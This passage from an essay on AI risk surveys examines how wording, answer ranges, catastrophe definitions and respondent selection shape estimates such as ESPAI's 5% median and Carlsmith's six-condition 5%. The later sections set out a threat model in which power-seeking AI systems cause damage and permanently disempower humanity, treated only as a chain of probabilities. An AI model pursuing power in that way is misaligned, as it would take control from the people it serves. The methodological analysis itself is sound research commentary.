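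Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" could raise ESPAI's means, since researchers type their answers freely and could reasonably have no idea about this subject. If 10 researchers in every 100 had typed 50% for this reason, they would account for 5 of the 16.2 points in the mean, which would be 12.4% without them. The median would probably stay at 5%, because the 45th percentile is also 5%, though it is vulnerable to respondents who express small probabilities badly.

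When a question is about one event, people may answer 50% because they are unsure or because they tend to give each outcome an equal share. Researchers can't tell which from a cluster of answers at 50%. A follow-up question could help by asking everyone who answered 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure.

### Ranges that suggest an answer

A survey can offer a set of ranges instead of a box to fill in. This makes answering easier, but people may treat the ranges as information about what is normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed this in 1985, in *Response Scales*, by asking Germans how much television they watched each day. For some, the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". For others, they ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16% reported watching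 more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second. Few people know exactly how much they watch, so respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the list described an average viewer and placed themselves relative to it.

Estimates of AI risk should be at least as susceptible to the range of answers offered, because hardly anyone has an exact figure in mind. The blog Slate Star Codex discussed an online calculator of AI risk that offered probabilities from 90% down to 0.01%. Some readers were indignant that they couldn't choose one in a million. They noticed the limit because they already held a firm view. Someone without a firm view might have taken 0.01% for the lowest estimate a sensible person could give.

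Options described in words can have the same effect. FRI gave its panel of experts slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The critic who cited the 750,000-fold difference objected that none of the three described near-stagnation, so the list implied considerable progress. The author who had replied about that difference answered that "best match" covers slower outcomes too. Someone who expects stagnation should therefore predict that most of the panel will choose "slow". But the list may still have changed what people considered slow.

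### The Harvard audience

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed an audience before and after a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. People chose one of seven labelled ranges, and their analysis used the midpoint of each range. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares these answers with ESPAI's 5%.

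| Range | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Using midpoints can by itself raise an estimate. A researcher who types 5% in ESPAI would fall in the Harvard survey's second range and count as 12.5%, so the same opinions would produce a median two and a half times as high. But no midpoint is more than 10 points above the bottom of its range, and the Harvard mean of 50.5% was 34 points above ESPAI's. Most of the gap must therefore come from people choosing higher ranges.

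The ranges may have encouraged that. Only one of the seven is below 5%, where many of ESPAI's answers lie, so 4% and one in a billion count as the same answer. The middle option, where people look for the average view, is "roughly a coin flip", which may also attract anyone who would say "fifty-fifty" for lack of an opinion. Before the talk, only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their estimate.

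If people had picked ranges at random, their mean would have been 50%, and 57% of them would have chosen 40% or higher. The audience's figures were nearly identical, at 50.5% and 57%. But 61% of the audience chose the same range after the talk as before, compared with about 14% expected by chance, so they weren't answering at random. The scale may still have strongly influenced their answers, because people saw the same seven ranges both times and could have chosen the same position on the scale twice.

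For the same reason, the change in people's answers during the evening is more trustworthy than the level of those answers. Of the 35 people who switched ranges, 29 moved to a higher one, which the answer format can't easily explain.

Schwarz's method would show how much the ranges affect the answers. Half of an audience would choose from these seven ranges, and the other half would choose from seven that start at "under 0.01%" and end with a single range for everything above 20%. If fewer people in the second half chose more than 20%, the difference would be due to the ranges.

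This audience differed from ESPAI's researchers in several other ways. They had chosen to attend a talk by Soares based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. About 180 people came, and the main results cover the 89 who completed both surveys, half of whom worked outside academia. AI had also advanced a great deal since ESPAI's researchers answered in 2023.

The question also included the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This can raise an answer considerably without any bias. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody will restrain the companies, and puts the risk at 60% in that case and 5% otherwise. Their overall estimate is 27%, but their correct answer to the Harvard question is 60%.

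Another question in the survey suggests how unusual the audience was. It asked, in the same words as two earlier polls, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since those polls, but the wording can't explain these differences. A similar difference between audiences probably accounts for much of the gap between 50% and 5%.

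## Comparing surveys that define the catastrophe differently

The Harvard audience was asked about almost the same catastrophe as the researchers surveyed by ESPAI. Most other AI risk surveys differ both in whom they ask and in how they define catastrophe. The word can mean anything from a $100 billion loss to the death of everyone, and the percentages are often quoted without the definition.

### What each survey counted

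The XPT asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) separate questions about AI causing extinction and AI causing a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, surveyed people who work on long-term AI risk. He asked, without mentioning deaths, how likely it was that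 the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been".

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defined the catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set a much lower bar of a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Fifty-nine people who attended a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". That question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would also count.

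| Catastrophe | Deadline | Condition | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | XPT experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | The same people | Medians 12% and 2.13% |
| AI decisions do as much harm as all-out nuclear war | This century | None | NLP researchers, 2022 | 36% agree it is plausible |
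| The future loses much of its value because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | None | None | 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Median 30% |
| AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | None | 11 concerned and 11 sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Medians 20% and 0.12% |
| AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | 272 experts, 2025 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
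| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Median 25% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (ESPAI, general version) | None | None | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% |

A broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it contains, but few of these events contain one another. If an AI-designed virus killed a billion people and the rest of humanity recovered, that would be a catastrophe in the XPT but not in ESPAI. If AI systems permanently took power without hurting anyone, only ESPAI would count it. A person could therefore give either question the higher probability without contradiction.

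The NLP result is a rate of agreement, not a probability. Respondents might call such a catastrophe plausible whether they see a 1% or a 60% chance of it. Agreement with a statement can also hide quite different views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but either percentage alone would misrepresent people who hold both.

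### The same forecasters at two thresholds

The XPT provides a better test of the definition's effect because the same groups judged both catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives their median estimates for each from all causes, which can be compared with the figures for AI.

| Risk by 2100 | Respondents | Extinction | Catastrophe | Ratio |
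|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 3% | 12% | 4 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| All causes | Experts | 6% | 20% | 3.3 |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 1% | 9% | 9 |

Lowering the threshold from nearly everyone to a tenth of humanity raised the estimates by a factor of 3 to 9, far more than any of ESPAI's small wording changes changed the estimated probability of catastrophe. An increase is the logical result, since the lower threshold defines a different, broader event.

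XPT participants saw both questions, which probably helped them distinguish the two outcomes. Somebody who has just given a number for the death of 10% of humanity will notice that extinction is worse and adjust the next answer. A person who sees only one question may react to the general idea of an AI disaster and pay little attention to the threshold. The XPT can't show how much estimates would differ between two randomly assigned groups that each saw one definition.

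The definition also affects how far apart the two groups seem to be. The experts' median for extinction through AI was about 8 times the superforecasters'. For the broader category of catastrophe, the ratio fell to 5.6, but the difference grew from 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points.

### Wider outcomes and a longer time span

The same ambiguity matters even more in Rosenberg and colleagues' follow-up to the XPT. They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group was made up of nine superforecasters and two subject experts. Staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the experts for the concerned group. Both groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose slightly, from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's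 fell from 25% to 20%.

After one participant suggested asking about other outcomes, the researchers drew up a list of 11, six of which were clearly bad. Three of the six were extinction caused by deliberate human misuse of AI, by deliberate action by AI, or by accident. The fourth was a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level. In the last two, average life satisfaction in the median country is below 4 out of 10, because of either human misuse of AI or AI itself. (The median country in 2020–22 was Bolivia, at 5.7.) Participants then estimated the chance of any of the six happening by 2100, in the following century, and in the rest of the next thousand years.

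| Event | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or million-year collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 points |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 points |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' estimates came from the wider set of outcomes, which cut it from 167 to less than 5. In percentage points, the wider set increased the gap, and only the longer time span reduced it. The study's headline finding, that the two groups agree more about a broader set of risks over the next thousand years, therefore combines two changes with different effects. Nobody gave a probability for extinction alone over a thousand years, which would have shown the effect of the longer span by itself.

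Extinction accounts for very little of the sceptics' 7.6%. Their medians were 4% and 2.5% for the two worlds with low life satisfaction and 1% for the loss of half the population. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%. The concerned group's medians for extinction add up to 15.5%, far more than their medians for the other three outcomes. A newspaper report that both groups feared "an AI catastrophe" would not show that most sceptics meant a miserable future while most of the concerned group meant human extinction.

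The question's division of time may have raised the totals a little. It offered three periods for a bad outcome and one option for none, so splitting probability equally among the four options would put 75% on a bad outcome within 1,000 years. Under Clemen and Ulu's weighted average, if everyone gave that equal split a weight of 0.1, the unbiased figures would be about 36% and 25% instead of 40% and 30%. The gap between the groups would be much the same, so this bias can't explain why they came closer together.

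Some participants changed their forecasts because they had thought harder about the definition. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast slightly after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over and humans survive, and put about 10% on such a takeover. They hadn't become less worried about losing control, so the same change of mind would not have changed their forecast in ESPAI, which counts disempowerment.

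One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues started at 0.1%, having overlooked that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count, and later raised the forecast to 0.3%. The sceptic then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that the study's economic threshold, a world economy below $1 trillion a year, implied that about 85% of people had died. Participants had weeks to work through such details, whereas someone who reaches the extinction-or-disempowerment question at the end of a 15-minute survey has perhaps a minute.

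The study also shows that people can give consistent forecasts if somebody checks them. The researchers compared each participant's probability of catastrophe with their answers about what would follow from various events by 2030, and asked them to revise any numbers that contradicted each other. They discarded only 13 of 647 sets of answers, six that stayed incoherent and seven that implied catastrophe was certain or impossible if the event didn't happen, which the researchers took for a mistake. ESPAI has no such step, which may be one reason its averages violate the rules of probability.

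### Different people and different definitions

When two surveys have different respondents, the gap between their results combines the effect of the definition with the effects of who answered, when, and in what format. The gap alone is not enough to determine the size of each effect. Two surveys of much the same community illustrate this problem.

Bensinger sent his questions to about 117 people at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was 20% for a drastically worse future caused by too little technical safety research, and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. Another team had surveyed an overlapping community not long before, and its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% to an "existential catastrophe" due to AI. That definition was broader than Bensinger's in that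 it also covered people misusing AI, yet the median was a third of his 30% figure.

There are at least three plausible reasons:

- **Respondents.** MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, and 1 of 43 in the other. Their median was 70%. But without MIRI staff and people who named no employer, Bensinger's median was still 26%.
- **Answer format.** Bensinger's respondents typed a probability. The other team offered a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal.
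- **Definition.** "Existential catastrophe" may have made people think of extinction, while "drastically less" could describe a pleasant future that falls far short of the best possible one.

The third reason mattered when readers discussed Bensinger's results. He regarded the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book on existential risk is a standard reference, reserves the term for the loss of most of that potential. A future worth 60% of the best possible one would be a catastrophe under Bensinger's definition but not Ord's. One respondent couldn't tell whether a wonderful but imperfect future should count, and gave a number in between.

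The 2026 summit survey shows how much the choice of respondents can affect estimates when the wording is similar. Attendees gave a mean probability of 34% (median 25%) to extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, compared with 14.4% (median 5%) in the ESPAI version with a 100-year limit. Part of the gap may come from the definition, because the summit's question covered all causes and didn't require the disempowerment to be "severe". But the attendees have chosen to work on existential risk, and one reader objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas. AI also advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

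Even the XPT's two groups differed in more than expertise. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

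In the XPT, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe were 4 to 6 times as high as estimates for extinction from AI. Who answered made a larger difference, since the experts' estimate for extinction was 8 times the superforecasters'. In the 2023 study, which selected people for their disagreement, the groups' estimates differed by a factor of 167. If one survey reports 25% and another reports 5%, the definition therefore may not be the main reason.

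### A scale on which $100 billion is a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts assessed 24 risks, from AI-generated misinformation to dangerous capabilities, and divided their probability for each among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

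The levels combine very different harms. "Substantial" means up to 99 casualties or up to $100 million in losses. "Severe" extends to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses, and "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. As described in the paper, a $50 billion loss falls between the top two levels. An outcome can also be catastrophic without any deaths, for instance if democracy collapses worldwide. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage to one region of the United States, so an AI disaster could reach the top of this scale while leaving most of the world largely unaffected.

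The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies add no new AI safeguards. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. The XPT's experts had given AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, 70 years later, but they defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the same person could easily believe both estimates.

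Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of their scale, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%, which would change the count of 18.

The number of levels may matter as well. With five levels, the equal share for "catastrophic" is 20%. If the experts put a weight of 0.24 on equal shares, as the 2023 ESPAI answers would imply on one reading, that alone would add 4.8 percentage points to every risk. When the experts judged a scenario with practical safeguards, all 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The bias may explain that minimum, since it would produce a similar figure for a risk that people considered negligible, but nobody has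 tested the scale with a different number of levels.

The 24 estimates cannot be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI system that helps somebody build a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and the same disaster would then appear twice. Treating eighteen risks of 10% each as independent would ignore this overlap and give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

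### How much of the answer is literal extinction

ESPAI's 5% is an upper limit for the median probability of extinction itself, and Katja Grace suspects that extinction makes up only a small part of it. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, she bases this on written comments and on her experience that AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. She also thinks the distinction between extinction and permanent disempowerment is unimportant for many purposes, because a permanently powerless humanity would be about as bad as none. That is reasonable for deciding whether to worry, but less helpful to someone who wants to know how likely people are to die.

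Respondents who explained their answers in other surveys often treated extinction and permanent disempowerment very differently. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of ending in literal extinction. If ESPAI's median respondent thought of disempowerment as a takeover and agreed with him, extinction would account for only 1.25 percentage points of the 5%. But this calculation applies one researcher's guess to other people's answers, and extinction's true share of the 5% could be anything from none to all.

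Disempowerment is also much vaguer than extinction. The attendees who commented on the summit's question disagreed about whether humanity would be disempowered if AI ran the world according to human wishes. One said such a future wouldn't count as disempowerment as long as people's considered preferences still had a major influence. Another thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad at all, and a third asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

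Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If this kind of displacement counted as disempowerment, the typical concerned participant would have to put the chance of disempowerment by 2100 at well over 50%, although the group's median for an existential catastrophe was 20%. Even the typical sceptic would expect disempowerment eventually.

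The researchers note that not everyone would see such a displacement as bad. Their good outcomes include a world where AI makes all the decisions and people rate their lives at 9 out of 10. An ESPAI respondent could reasonably put the same world under "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". ESPAI could remove much of this ambiguity by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately and saying whether being well treated but powerless counts as disempowerment.

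### Shortened labels

Reports on these surveys seldom have room for the definitions of the outcome categories. The abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper refers to "outcomes as bad as human extinction", which doesn't mention disempowerment but could still include it. The headlines that Scientific American described went further and presented the result as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace warns in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that simplifying the answers to a "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind.

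Researchers also shorten labels when they cite surveys. Field writes that roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey saw more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes", a phrase that could cover far milder events than the survey describes. Saeri and colleagues name the event accurately but don't specify which group estimated its probability. They cite the XPT's forecasters as giving a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

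A more serious confusion arose in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publicly said there was a chance of AI causing literal human extinction within a decade. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, explained the background to the warning. It says that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or a loss of control to others. It also includes a chart of the Delphi results under a headline about everyone dying.

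The chart is correctly labelled "catastrophic harm", but the article never mentions the threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion. A reader could easily conclude that experts see a 21.5% chance of AI killing everyone by 2030. That would be a misreading, because the chart shows a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false information, and hardly anybody believes misinformation is that likely to cause human extinction within five years.

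The article then lists well-known people's estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Each person may have a different event and deadline in mind, so these similar figures could equally reflect quite different opinions.

### Forecasts of opinions reported as probabilities

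A label can also misstate what kind of number it describes, for example by presenting a forecast share of experts as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the more than 300 experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. On average, they forecast that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the end of 2030. When the institute announced the result in 2025, it said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

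*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* first objected that a scenario can be the best match of three without coming true. One of the report's authors agreed and promised to add this qualification. The critic then raised a deeper problem. If a forecast says that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning isn't necessarily 55% and might be 90%. Similarly, a forecast that 23% of a panel will choose "rapid" isn't a probability that progress will be rapid.

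A simple case shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognize it, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share to expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

but the most likely share is 10%, because progress probably won't be rapid. The expert could therefore sensibly answer 26% or 10%, depending on how they understood the task, and neither is the 20% they believe. The expected share equals the probability only in special cases, for example if the whole panel is certain to agree on the right answer.

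The institute asked forecasters how a panel would vote because their forecasts could then be compared with the vote and rewarded for accuracy, whereas nobody can objectively score a forecast that progress will be "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that it is worth knowing what an expert thinks other experts will conclude, particularly if the expert is stubborn. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify calling the answers probabilities of the scenario.

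By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its public summary to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But at least one participant, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question and given his own probability of that scenario. Others probably did the same, since the question came with more than three pages of scenarios. The 23% is therefore presumably still a mixture of predicted votes and personal probabilities. Asking for both numbers, one after the other, would have kept them separate.

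### Language models given ESPAI's question

Published estimates now also influence the answers of language models trained on many of them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave ESPAI's general extinction-or-disempowerment question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was 10%, twice that of the 1,321 researchers, and their mean was 10.2%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%.

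The models' answers varied much less than the researchers'. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which makes the models' spread look a little smaller. Based on the variation between runs, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of the reported 4.6, still far below the researchers' 23.

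Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and ESPAI's own results may well have been in their training data. If so, the 10% partly reflects earlier surveys, including any confusion about definitions in those surveys and in reports about them. Newer models gave more similar answers, which could mean that they share more sources. Kauk warns that AI systems may be conveying a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

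The models' task also differed slightly from the researchers'. After the question, the prompt included a request for a 90% range around the estimate and for the most likely cause, along with descriptions of four possible causes and examples such as engineered pathogens and automated warfare. ESPAI's respondents saw none of this beside their question. Support theory would predict that people give a higher answer after such a list. It is unknown whether the list raised the models' answers, because every model received the same prompt.

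The models' estimates did rise with price, which Kauk uses as a rough measure of capability. The typical estimate was 7% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might have been trained on more writing by people who worry about it, and the price comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Language models could still be useful for studying definitions. A person who has just answered a question about disempowerment will remember it when answering the next one about extinction, but each request to a model can start with no memory of the last. The same 241 models could therefore estimate the probability of extinction alone, disempowerment alone, and both together, without one answer affecting another. The results would describe models, not people, but they would help show where the 10% comes from.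 If extinction alone also got 10%, the answers would probably reflect a familiar number for "AI risk" more than the event in the question.

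## Estimates multiplied from a chain of steps

Some analysts estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by breaking the event into parts, estimating each one and combining the results, instead of making a single judgment. The parts can be alternative routes to catastrophe, any of which is enough, or conditions that must all hold. Adding a route can only raise the total. For example, three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9³). Adding a condition can only lower the total, and three independent conditions with a 50% chance each give 12.5%.

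Listing the routes to a catastrophe also tends to raise people's estimates because it brings more evidence to mind, as support theory predicts. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditions usually produces a low estimate, and critics argue that it is often too low.

### Six conditions and a product of 5%

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. It concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith lists six conditions for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The last column of the table shows each of his probabilities raised by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%.

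| Condition | Carlsmith | Product so far | Plus 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% |
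| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 50% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **12.7%** |

A 10-point disagreement about any one condition is small, but adding 10 points to all six multiplies the result by 2.5. Subtracting 10 points from each gives 1.6%. Changes to the lowest probabilities matter most, since raising 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising 95% to 100% increases it by a twentieth. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the conditions. He also admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

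In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total. Because that total is the product of several steps' probabilities, small increases in each could have doubled it.

Carlsmith's 5% happens to match ESPAI's median, but it covers only one kind of AI catastrophe and stops at 2070.

### Why each step must assume the earlier ones

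The probability that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

so every number after the first has to be an estimate for a world in which the earlier conditions already hold. Carlsmith follows this rule. His 65% for the fourth condition isn't the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by 2070. It is the chance of one if APS systems are feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, and safe ones are much harder to build.

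Ignoring the rule can change the answer a great deal. Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careless world, each of three things has a 90% chance of going wrong, and in a careful world, each has a 10% chance. Each thing on its own therefore has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if the first thing goes wrong, the world is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance of going wrong. If both go wrong, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%.

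### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of the report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects the probabilities of twelve reviewers, including two whose reviews came later. Another reviewer, an economist, declined to publish a review.

The twelve totals run from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%. The middle two are 2% and 3.5%, so Carlsmith's 5% is not far above the median. The reviewers disagreed about nearly every condition. For example, their estimates of the chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 ranged from 10% to over 99%.

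The lowest total came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third condition 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. If he had given both 40%, as Carlsmith did, and kept his other answers the same, his total would have been about 0.7%, more than 30,000 times as high. Because the answers are multiplied, very low answers to individual conditions make the total far lower still. Someone with an estimate that low who was asked for a single percentage would probably have typed 0% or 1%.

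Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six conditions and an overall probability. For eight of them, the overall probability is within a percentage point of the product of the six, so they presumably got it by multiplying. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall probability of 65%, although his six probabilities multiply to 44%. He worried that the method produces estimates that are too low, but some of his extra 21 percentage points may also be for catastrophes that don't meet all six conditions.

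### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid $231,000 for a review by superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment. They answered alone, questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and then updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the medians.

| Condition | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
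|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mainly about whether people would stop dangerous systems in time, and about how bad it would be if they failed. This can't be seen from their overall estimates alone. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three conditions multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for his.

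Carlsmith considers the sixth condition largely an ethical question, which forecasting skill doesn't settle. Leaving it out raises the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.5%. The outcome without that condition is also closer to the one in ESPAI's question, because ESPAI respondents can count permanent and severe disempowerment without deciding whether it ruins humanity's potential.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians for each condition. This doesn't prove that any of them contradicted themselves, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two conditions. The first answers 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The products of their answers are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each condition is 20%,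 and those medians multiply to 4%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median of the products.

Some individual superforecasters seem to have multiplied their probabilities for each step to get their total. One gave the last two conditions 0.1% each and put the total at 0.000009%, almost exactly the product of their six answers.

Two further questions show how much the definition of the first step matters. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the answers are compatible because the two thresholds differ, but doubts that the difference justifies such a large gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.4%, twelve times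 the product of the six medians. The later deadline explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it, unless the superforecasters expected a long delay between AGI and catastrophe.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. As Yudkowsky points out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump then passed the first four, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, while Silver's estimates implied 25%.

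Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that an event can happen without passing through every listed stage. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied this to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each condition about 50%, which multiplies out to 1.6% with six conditions and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares suspected it mostly reflected the method. His own quick estimates were 77% with three conditions and 69% with six, and he thought both were too low.

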